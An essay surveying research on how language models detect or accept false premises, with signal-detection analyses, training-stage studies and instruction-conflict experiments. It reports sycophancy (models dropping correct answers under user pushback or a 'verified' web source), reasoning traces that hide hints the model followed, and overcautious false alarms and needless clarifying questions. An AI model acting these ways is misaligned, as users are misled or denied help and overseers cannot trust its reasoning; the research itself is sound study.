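Developers can make a system object more often by having it list the presuppositions of every question and check each one before answering. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested several methods of this kind on both sound and flawed questions. Across almost all models and settings, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones.

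Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the checking step, where models tend to reject whatever they can't prove. In one test, they took presuppositions from cancer questions written by a language model and verified by experts, and asked models whether each was true. Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning or outside documents, correctly rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions, but it also rejected 78 of 116 true ones. Qwen 2.5 7B, with all the retrieved documents in its context, rejected every false presupposition and 108 of the 116 true ones. It would have received a perfect score on a benchmark containing only false presuppositions.

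To see what this would mean in practice, one needs to know how common false presuppositions are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions that people had really put to chatbots, and about 13 had one. If a system checked 1,000 such questions and performed as Gemini 3 Flash did on the cancer presuppositions, it would face 130 flawed questions and 870 sound ones:

- correct objections: 0.93 × 130 ≈ 121
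- false alarms: 0.67 × 870 ≈ 585

Only about one objection in six would be justified. Users would soon learn to ignore them.

The calculation applies an error rate from cancer questions to everyday ones, and with a sample of 100, the true share of flawed questions could easily be 8% or 20%. But false alarms would dominate at either figure. When Wang and colleagues' results are weighted by their estimate that 13% of questions are flawed, just answering the question scores best, even though this method rarely rejects a false presupposition. The weighting treats a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad, which may be wrong in medicine, where going along with a patient's mistake can do more harm than an unnecessary correction.

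### A strict threshold or a blind model

An audit of Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters, found the opposite pattern, with few objections and almost no false alarms. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) gave the model 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist, and 150 that it should have been able to answer. It abstained on 34 of the 110 (30.9%) and wrongly refused 1 of the 150 (0.7%). Abstaining here includes declining to answer as well as challenging the premise, so it is a looser standard than premise critique.

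The model misses most false premises, but that alone doesn't show that it can't recognize them. If it couldn't, it would abstain equally often on questions with false premises and on sound ones. Psychologists use signal-detection theory to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they report a difference. The theory assumes that each question gives the responder some amount of evidence that its premise is false. Flawed questions give more on average, but the amounts overlap, because a sound question may contain an unfamiliar name and a flawed one may look ordinary. The responder objects whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

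Let H be the rate of objections to flawed questions and F the rate of false alarms. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of question, two numbers describe the responder:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, and proportions below one half give negative values. A sensitivity of 0 means the responder can't tell the two kinds of question apart. A threshold of 0 is neutral, halfway between the two averages, and a higher threshold means the responder needs more evidence before objecting.

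For the on-device model, z(0.309) is about −0.50 and z(1/150) is about −2.48. Therefore:

d′ ≈ −0.50 + 2.48 = 1.98

c ≈ ½ × (0.50 + 2.48) = 1.49

In these terms, the model distinguishes flawed questions from sound ones fairly well, but has a very strict threshold for objecting. With the same sensitivity, other thresholds would give quite different results:

| Threshold | Objections to flawed questions | False alarms |
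|---|---|---|
| As measured (c ≈ 1.5) | 31% | 0.7% |
| Looser (c ≈ 0.7) | 63% | 5% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 84% | 16% |

H − F, the score used earlier for behavioural assessment, is 0.30 in the top row and 0.68 in the bottom row. A low score can therefore come from a strict threshold as well as from poor discrimination.

In Wang and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of false presuppositions and 23.7% of true ones in artificial questions built from Wikidata, an online database of facts. Its sensitivity is about 2.2, close to the on-device model's, but its threshold for objecting is on the lenient side, at −0.4. Gemini caught three times as large a share of false premises as the on-device model, mostly because it objected more readily. The two models were tested on different questions, so the comparison is loose.

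The on-device figure is rough because it depends on a single false alarm. Three false alarms out of 150 would lower the sensitivity to about 1.6, and none would make it infinite. The sound questions also weren't matched versions of the flawed ones, unlike the four versions of the library problem, so the model may have abstained because the topics were unfamiliar, without responding to the premise.

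More fundamentally, one pair of rates can't confirm that the model's evidence is graded, as the theory assumes. The model might recognize about 30% of the false premises with certainty and have no evidence about the rest. Lowering its threshold would then add false alarms, and it would catch more false premises only by chance. Telling these cases apart requires a second pair of rates from the same model under a different instruction. If the model objected to 63% of false premises when told to check for errors, with 5% false alarms, that result would support the theory's assumption.

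Pandey and colleagues had the model answer the same question several times and abstain if the answers disagreed. Confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%. This is a version of the regeneration test from the role-play account, in which an answer that changes between samples is probably made up. So a false premise can affect how much a model's answers vary, even when each one sounds certain.

In the Sphinx queries, firm wording seems mainly to make Gemini 2.5 Pro less ready to object, rather than less able to tell true claims from false ones. If every failure to affirm a true claim counts as a false alarm, the model's sensitivity falls only slightly between the neutral question and the demand, from about 1.8 to 1.6, while its threshold for objecting rises from about −0.1 to 0.6. By the same calculation, the sensitivity of GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model, falls from about 1.2 to 0.3, so firm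 wording seems to make its replies depend much less on whether the claim is true. The calculation is approximate, since a noncommittal reply to a true claim isn't really an objection.

### Moses, the captain and the missing sister

People let false premises pass too. In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that Noah had the Ark. Politeness can't explain this, because the participants were told to say "wrong" if they noticed an error. People miss the error more often when the wrong name has more in common with the right one.

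A very early ChatGPT showed a similar pattern. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave it questions such as one about the comic strip in which Snoopy, who is a dog, is a black and white cat. Like the people in the 1981 experiment, it had instructions to report errors. It reported 13% of close substitutes such as "cat" and 17% of more distant ones such as "mouse". It never reported an error when the question correctly said "dog", so it had some ability to detect errors but a strict threshold for reporting them. The difference between 13% and 17% is small, and it was no longer statistically significant without the examples that appear in the published human studies.

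Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, put the same 50 new questions of this kind to people and models. One asked which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, though the church is in Barcelona. Another asked where on their bodies whales have gills. The researchers recruited 500 people online, excluded 45 who admitted using outside help, and gave each person one of the 50 questions along with three maths puzzles.

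| Respondent | Recognized the false premise | Gave the tempting answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 18% | 72% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 74% | not given here |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 88% | not given here |

Telling the GPT-3 model to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions raised its score from 18% to 54%. The instruction to check had a similar effect in Premise Critique Bench.

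The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. When a model gave the tempting answer, Hagendorff and colleagues separately asked it for the relevant fact, such as where the Sagrada Familia is, and reclassified the answer if the model answered incorrectly. They describe no such check for people, some of whom may not have known, for example, that whales lack gills. The study also had no matching questions with true premises, so we can't compare how often models and people wrongly reject a true premise. Since GPT-4 did much better than people on these questions, the study counts against any general claim that models are worse than people at detecting false premises.

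The "age of the captain" problem is closer to the library problem. Around 1980, researchers at a mathematics education institute in Grenoble told 97 pupils, roughly seven to nine years old, that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and asked how old the captain was. Of them, 76 worked out an age from the numbers, for instance by adding them to get 36. The false premise is that the information is enough to answer the question, though nothing stated in the problem is false or contradictory.

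These children may have answered "36" because of what they expected from school problems, rather than because they thought livestock determines a captain's age. A problem from a teacher nearly always has an answer, and students get it by combining the numbers. The French mathematics educator Guy Brousseau called such unspoken expectations the didactic contract. A child who follows them may never think about the situation described, or may find the question silly and still give the answer the teacher seems to want. The answer "36" alone doesn't show which happened, just as "20" alone in the library problem doesn't show whether a model registered the contradiction.

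Ordinary conversation gives people a further reason to go along with a premise. If a colleague says, "I have to go, my sister is picking me up," you may not have known that she has a sister, but you take it as given without asking for proof. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation. He compared what the participants in a conversation take for granted to the score in a baseball game, with one difference. What they take for granted tends to change so that the last remark counts as acceptable, provided that nobody objects, whereas a baseball score doesn't change to make it legal for a batter to walk to first base after three balls instead of four.

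Accommodation makes sense because speakers usually know more about their own sisters than listeners do. It is a weaker defence of answering "Edison" to the question about the linguist, since the listener is supposed to know more than the person asking. Still, listeners sometimes ignore a mistake they notice because it doesn't matter. If someone points at a train and asks what colour the bus is, "red" may be a helpful answer.

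*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of case with 20 models that can process images. Each conversation began with three questions that described an object in a picture correctly, followed by seven that described it wrongly. On average, the models corrected the user about 56% of the time when the description misidentified the object, 41% when it gave a wrong property such as colour, and 15% when it gave the wrong location. They "corrected" only about 1% of the accurate descriptions. Ma and colleagues don't count an uncorrected answer as an error, because the model may have been accommodating the user or failed to detect the mismatch. Either could explain the low rate for locations. A listener can often tell which train you mean even if you say "left" instead of "right", but a model may also be bad at telling left from right in pictures.

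If answering "two" doesn't show that people can't assess whether Moses had an ark, then answering "Thomas Edison" doesn't show that a model can't assess whether Edison was a linguist. But we credit people with the ability because they say "Noah" when asked who built the Ark, and they usually see the mistake at once when someone points it out. To credit a model with it, we need similar evidence from that model's own answers to neutral questions and instructions to check the premise, and some models do much better on those than others.

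Even if models and people go along with false premises at similar rates, they may do so for different reasons. A child may want to please a teacher, a paid survey participant may be hurrying, and a listener may decide that correcting a friend isn't worth the interruption. Hurrying can't explain a language model's behavior, because the model processes every token of the question however trivial the task. On Frankish's account, it also has no needs that keeping a friend happy would serve. If it still tends to go along with users, the reason is most likely in the text and ratings used to train it.

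## What training after pretraining changes

A base model given the question about the linguist and the lightbulb might answer it, add five more trivia questions, or continue with a forum argument, while an assistant model replies to the user. The training that causes this difference can also make a model more or less likely to object to a false premise.

### How further training changes the probabilities

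*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training, in which supervised fine-tuning follows pretraining. During fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict text, but from a curated collection of prompts and responses that is much narrower than the pretraining data. If the responses correct false premises, the model learns to write corrections, but if every prompt is sound and every response goes straight to an answer, it learns to go straight to an answer.

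In preference training, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers can train a second model to predict these choices and use its predictions as a score, called a reward. Other methods skip the second model and raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

Some developers add reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the solutions that reached the correct answer more probable.

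Training on rewards usually tries to maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how much the model's probabilities have changed, and β sets how heavily that change counts. In theory, the best result is the starting model's distribution with each reply reweighted by its reward:

new P(reply | context) ∝ old P(reply | context) × e^(reward / β)

On the invented trivia page from earlier, the chance of a correction was 0.091 when the premise was 90% likely to be false and 0.019 when it was 10% likely to be false. If β is 0.5 and one kind of reply gets one point more reward than the other, training multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded kind by e², or about 7.4.

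| Which reply earns the extra point | Chance of a correction, premise 90% likely to be false | Chance of a correction, premise 10% likely to be false |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.091 | 0.019 |
| Always the correction | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Always going along | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| The correction on the doubtful question, going along on the other | 0.43 | 0.003 |

In the first three rows, the odds of a correction are about five times higher for the doubtful premise than for the other premise. A reward that always favours the same kind of reply therefore only changes the model's threshold for objecting. In the last row, the odds are about 280 times higher, and to learn that behaviour the network has to compute something that differs between the two questions.

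Real training only approximates this result, because the model learns from replies it happens to produce. One common method draws a group of replies, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the program draws four replies to the flawed library problem, and only the one that objects gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the objection scores about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If none of the four objects, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training can make the model object more often only if it already objects sometimes.

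### Whether plausibility is still the standard

A base model's probabilities are forecasts of how a text will continue. If the model gives a correction a 43% probability on pages where writers make one only 9% of the time, the forecast is wrong, and training will lower that probability. After supervised fine-tuning, the probabilities forecast what the writers of the training examples would say. After training on rewards, a 43% probability of a correction may not match how often corrections occur in any collection of texts, and this mismatch isn't an error.

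*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of how the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions compare with how often those answers were right. The base model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities matched the model's accuracy less closely.

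So "plausible given prior text" is now only part of the standard. The formula still includes the probability the starting model gave each reply, so a reply that model would almost never produce stays rare unless its reward is very high.

Those who think a model only continues its context can accept this change, which Shanahan's description of a model trained on human ratings already covers. But they need to adjust their argument, because it relied on a gap between facts about text and facts about the world, and a reward can narrow that gap. If a program checks answers against a correct key, and the key marks flawed problems as flawed, then the reward depends on whether the premise holds. However, this checking happens during training, and the model can't repeat it for a new question that has no key.

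On Sutskever's view, later training mostly changes what the model does with an estimate it already has. Premise Critique Bench offers some support, because the models rarely objected to a premise on their own but did so more often when told to check it.

According to the third position, training after pretraining changes the model's function, which now depends on answer keys as well as raters. Kalai and colleagues also think people make too much of autocomplete. They argue that, statistically, the fact that a model produces text one word at a time matters no more than the fact that people speak that way.

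### When declining earns nothing

Kalai and colleagues use simple arithmetic to explain why models guess. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

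"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine mark answers strictly right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth may give some. The paper also describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

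Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, so that the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula). A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should decline. At 90%, it would expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and should answer.

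The same reasoning applies to premises. Suppose a model estimates that the library problem is 90% likely to be flawed, and that if it is sound, the answer is certainly 20. If the test's answer key contains only numbers, writing "20" scores 0.1 points on average and objecting scores nothing. If the key also credits justified objections, objecting scores 0.9 on average. Developers usually try to remove flawed problems from training sets, which would leave an answer key with only numbers. This may help explain why o4-mini, unprompted, mentioned so few of the flaws it could explain.

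Training may not reach the policy that earns the most reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the reward gives one point for a right answer and one point for saying that one is unsure, so a model that always declined would get full marks. Yet after this training, Qwen3-8B declined only 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. It got 40.2% of the others right, compared with 22.3% of the questions it attempted before the training. Out of 100 questions, it would decline about 55, answer 18 correctly and answer 27 incorrectly. If the model had been declining at random, its accuracy on the rest would have stayed near 22%.

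The model therefore had some internal signal that varied with whether it would answer correctly, and the reward trained it to act on that signal. However, these figures cover only its ability to recognize that it can't name a film's director, which is different from recognizing that the film doesn't exist.

Developers can also choose how much credit a model gets for declining to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0.3 and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 30% confident. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that moderate credit for declining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

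### Agreeing with the user

Researchers often blame preference training for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a suspected mechanism in which annotators favour replies that agree with the user and training then amplifies this bias. In the reweighting formula, a bonus of 0.2 points for agreeing would multiply the odds of agreement by 7.4 if β were 0.1. But according to the same paper, the evidence is mostly observational and doesn't clearly separate the possible causes.

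Yang and colleagues tested the explanation on three open models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. In one of their three tests, a user describes their background and opinions and asks which of two views the model supports. The table gives the percentage of replies that sided with the user.

| Model | Base | After supervised examples | After preference training | Released version |
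|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

On all three tests, the version trained only on supervised examples scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the preference-trained version. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause. The 92% figure makes their case look somewhat stronger than it is, because the base models already had high scores, and a model choosing at random would side with the user half the time. Tülu 3's score rose 19.9 points from the base model to the end of preference training, and preference training accounts for 7.2 of those points, more than a third.

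A test of replies to personal questions, including whether they accept the user's framing of the problem, better supports their conclusion. Supervised examples raised that score by 27 to 35 points, and preference training changed it by at most 4 points. OLMo 3's large late rise in the table came after a stage of reinforcement learning on checked answers, so a model can become more agreeable even after a stage meant to reward correctness.

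A model may also keep its answer under pressure simply because it was very sure to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate these two things. They measure how far the model's answer leads a rival answer, as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and then how much of that lead a user's claim takes away:

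push = lead before the claim − lead after the claim

If a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.2, the right answer's lead in log-probability is ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1. If a trained model gives them 0.96 and 0.01, the lead is about 4.6. A claim in the prompt that reduces the lead by 2 in both models changes the first model's answer but not the second's.

Using 13 model versions from five families, Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. The source of a claim in the question already affects base models' answers, so a professor's statement shifts them more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the released model ranked the claims in the same order as its base model. This fits the view that models learn which claims to rely on by learning to predict text, since professors are right more often than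 such strangers. But even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which recommends nothing, shifted the models' answers at least half as much as the professor's statement did, so much of the effect comes from merely mentioning an answer.

The other kind appears in conversation. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and 6% to 52% of their most firmly held ones. When the user suggested a different answer, every released version of OLMo 2 gave up all of its most firmly held answers. The released Qwen2.5 gave up nearly all of its most loosely held answers but only about a quarter of its most firmly held ones.

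Most of these models therefore did not assess the premise in the reason-giving sense. The study mainly covers models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answer without written reasoning. Firmness did matter in one released model, so further training doesn't inevitably lead to capitulation.

The two studies got different results for base models, which abandoned correct answers under pressure 59% to 78% of the time in Yang and colleagues' test. The difference may come from how much pressure the user applied. In Yang and colleagues' test, the user moved from a simple objection to claims of expertise, arguments and citations, whereas the user in Yao and colleagues' test gave no reasons.

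### Agreeing with a source

False premises also reach a model through search results and files. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has a museum's closing time right but changes it after finding a web page that calls another time "verified".

Researchers gave eight models trivia questions along with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had got right without it. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert.

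In three open models, Kumar and Chopra also found that deference to a source and deference to a user partly depend on different internal signals. They compared the network's activations with and without the source's note, then removed the average difference while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, this reduced agreement with the wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the wrong user by 17. Removing the corresponding component for the user's claim reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and agreement with the user by 42. A model that has learned to resist its users may therefore still accept a false premise from a document.

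Deferring to a source can be consistent with assessing a claim. A person who half remembers a closing time should usually believe the museum's website, and the word "verified" is some evidence if the reader has no reason to distrust it. But anyone can put that word on a web page, so a model that assesses the claim would have to consider whether anything supports the label.

### Training and prompting models to check

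In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect false premises in questions about pictures. Other models generated the questions, some with a true premise and some with a false one. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward the right format, the right answer and sound written reasoning. Another language model judged the reasoning, because a model can reach a correct verdict through a faulty argument.

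The gains were modest, with overall recognition rising from 75.9% to 79.5%. The model was right about 86.2% of the premises it called false, up from 84.0%, and 74.9% of those it accepted, up from 70.9%. Since both figures rose, the model wasn't just objecting more often, but a quarter of the premises it accepted were still false. The same automatic process produced the training and test questions, so the results don't show that the skill carries over to questions people write. They also don't show whether the training made the model worse at other tasks.

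A prompt can have a much larger effect. In *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), some instructions contain requirements that can't all be met, such as an email that must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When an instruction contained one conflict, GPT-4o asked for clarification 1% of the time. With a prompt telling it to look for conflicts and ask about them, it did so 96% of the time. It also asked for clarification on 40% of the instructions that contained no conflict, which it had never done without the prompt.

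| Model, with the prompt | Asks when there is a conflict | Asks when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84% | 22% |

The signal-detection formulas from the last section give GPT-4o a sensitivity of about 2.0 here and a threshold of about −0.75. Apple's on-device model had nearly the same sensitivity on false premises, but a threshold of 1.5. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it shows how two systems with similar sensitivity can annoy users for opposite reasons, GPT-4o because it constantly asks and Apple's model because it hardly ever objects.

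These are older models, and better ones might ask most of the justified questions and few needless ones. But the same trade-off appeared in 2026 in the methods Wang and colleagues tested, including automatic prompt optimization. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason before judging didn't solve the problem either. On the cancer presuppositions, reasoning added 5 correct rejections among the 100 false ones, but also 13 incorrect rejections among the 116 true ones. On the Wikidata questions, reasoning made almost no difference when the model could search the web. When the model had only a few retrieved passages, reasoning reduced the share of true presuppositions it accepted from 68% to 53%. Reasoning seems to have raised more doubts without supplying the facts needed to resolve them.

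### What written reasoning adds

Written steps can let a model do work it can't do in a single pass through the network. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word, checked it letter by letter, and found one. V3 reads tokens such as "EEP", which don't show the individual letters. Once R1 has written the letters separately, they are in its context and later steps can use them. In the library problem, a model can likewise write that 10% of 50 is 5 and 20% of 50 is 10, which puts both numbers in its context.

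A reasoning trace may not show how the model reached its verdict, because training that rewards only the final answer doesn't directly require the trace to be accurate. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes the dispute over how far traces can be trusted. Turpin and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, put hints in prompts and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found that models can continue to write steps long after they have settled on an answer. Emmons and colleagues, however, found that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the steps to solve the problem. Levy and colleagues suggest treating a trace as a written part of the model's computation instead of as a message to a reader.

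One way to test a reasoning trace is to delete steps and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this test to a range of models. In one example, the models had to judge whether a short text was positive or negative. GPT-5.4 wrote five steps, and its answer didn't depend on any one of them. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine, and 44% were necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 54% of its steps for school maths problems, though the study classes much of Gemini's reasoning as decoration. It attributes the more faithful traces of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning.

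A low figure doesn't prove that the reasoning was for show. The task may be so easy that the model needs no steps, or two steps may repeat the same point, so that deleting either one changes nothing.

In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), John Pavlus considers the science of AI reasoning far from settled. Apple researchers reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions, but he contrasts this with AI systems' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and an open research problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. These successes show that the systems can get very difficult answers right, but their reasoning traces may still leave out part of how they did it.

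A reasoning trace can mislead readers about how a model handles a flawed premise. The trace may mention a flaw that the reply omits, as happened with DeepSeek-R1 in the yarn problem. Or the reply may raise an objection that doesn't depend on the earlier "wait, these percentages conflict" in the trace. To test this, one could delete that sentence and any later one that repeats the point, then let the model continue. If the objection disappears in the flawed versions of the library problem, it depended on the deleted text. If the model still objects, it may be recomputing the conflict from the problem, or it may have detected the conflict before it wrote anything.

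## When the pattern in the text and the task pull apart

Most texts fit more than one pattern, so knowing that a model continues the pattern in its context isn't enough to tell us what it will write. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. The numbers he had practised fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that".

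Saul Kripke made the problem harder in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. All your past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, you say 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about you makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that fits what you have always meant by "plus". Kripke thinks no fact about you alone does, and philosophers still dispute this.

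The puzzle is about people, so it can't show that people follow rules while models only continue patterns. Its practical lesson is that experimenters who want to find out which rule a system follows need cases where the candidate rules give different answers.

Small models have trouble even when most of the examples agree. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four models worked examples of an unnamed operation, such as addition, and had them apply it to new numbers. They then changed one example to fit another operation, such as multiplication. Across this task and a similar one with invented words, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. When the change made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer fitted the changed example 81% of the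 time. The task's premise is that the examples are correct, and a reader who checked it would probably treat a single exception among eight as a mistake.

### Fifty answers against one instruction

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, test models on conversations where an instruction conflicts with a pattern in the text. In the simplest version, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 questions and write the assistant's answer to each one as "EU". When the user asks a new question, the model writes its own answer. "USA" would follow the user's instruction, and "EU" would continue the pattern of earlier answers.

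Five of these conditions call for one fixed word or sentence. Eight others call for a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the inserted answers are in French, or writing JavaScript when they are in Python. Camassa and Shiller ran 13 models on both kinds, with 35 sets of questions at each of twelve conversation lengths. These are the average rates at which some of the models followed the instruction:

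| Model | Fixed answers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Mean of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

Half of the conversation lengths had eight contrary answers or fewer, so the low averages don't come only from very long conversations. On fixed answers, four of the models in the table followed the instruction at most half the time after a single contrary answer, while Llama 3.3 still followed it 95% of the time after fifty. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for this difference, and results on a test of difficult science questions didn't predict which models would keep following the instruction.

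The content of the answers also matters. In one pair of conditions, the instruction asks for "The earth is round" and the pattern is "The earth is flat", or the reverse. Another pair does the same with "I love being helpful" and "I hate being helpful". Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when it asked for the true or friendly sentence and 6% of the time when it asked for the other one. The rule "write the true or friendly sentence" describes these results better than "follow the instruction" or "follow the pattern", though either of those could seem right if only one version were run. Llama 3.3 followed the instruction in both versions, and Gemma-3 27B hardly ever did in either.

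Some of the resistance seems to come from further training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the version trained only on supervised examples followed the task instructions 4% of the time. Preference training raised this to 22%, and reinforcement learning on checked answers did not raise it further.

Written reasoning made a much larger difference in the two models that Camassa and Shiller tested with and without it. Hermes-4 rose from 2% to 68% on fixed answers and from 4% to 60% on tasks. GPT-5.2 rose to 64% on fixed answers and 92% on tasks. Its exact gain on fixed answers is uncertain because the paper gives its rate without reasoning as 10% in the main results and 17% in this comparison.

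In one of Hermes-4's failures, the reasoning identifies "USA" as what the user asked for, describes the earlier "EU" answers as a mistake, and concludes that the response should be "USA", but the model then answers "EU". In another, after 43 French translations, the reasoning wavers, then concludes that the user probably meant French and asked for Russian by mistake. The model's French answer follows from that reasoning, whereas its "EU" answer contradicts the reasoning before it. Camassa and Shiller print only three traces, all from Hermes-4, so it is unclear how common either kind of failure is.

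### Whether the instruction still holds

The French case suggests an objection to counting these answers as failures. If an assistant has ignored an instruction fifty times and the user has carried on without complaint, perhaps the instruction no longer holds, and a model that also ignores it may have assessed the situation correctly.

One can put rough numbers on this, using the same kind of hidden variable as in the argument that prediction requires assessment. Suppose a reader starts out 99% sure that the instruction is in force. An assistant bound by it would slip and say "EU" on 5% of turns, and an assistant no longer bound by it would always say "EU". After one "EU", the chance that the instruction is in force is

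0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.83

After two it is about 0.20, and after three about 0.01. With these invented figures, a reader predicting the next line would choose "EU" after the second one. So a reader can give up an instruction early and still weigh the evidence well.

The inserted answers are evidence only if the assistant gave them, though. Camassa and Shiller had six models repeat the "USA" condition with a longer instruction, in which the user explained that the coming answers were prewritten, that this would stop at some point, and that the model should take care to answer "USA". An "EU" that someone else inserted is equally likely whether or not the instruction is in force, so in the calculation above, the reader should now stay at 99% however many "EU" answers there are.

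| Model | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

Five of the six models improved, so part of the original effect may come from treating the inserted answers as evidence. But four of those five still gave the contrary answer in a large share of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The objection can't account for these contrary answers, because the user had explained away the inserted ones. The average gain over all six models is 8 points and isn't statistically significant, mostly because Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute that fall to noise in a small sample. I find this hard to believe, since each conversation length had 15 trials and chance can't easily explain so large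 a fall. The longer instruction may have confused the model, for instance by mentioning "EU" as an answer it would be giving.

This comparison also used a different sampling setting from the main experiment, which may be one reason why GPT-5.2 starts at 73%.

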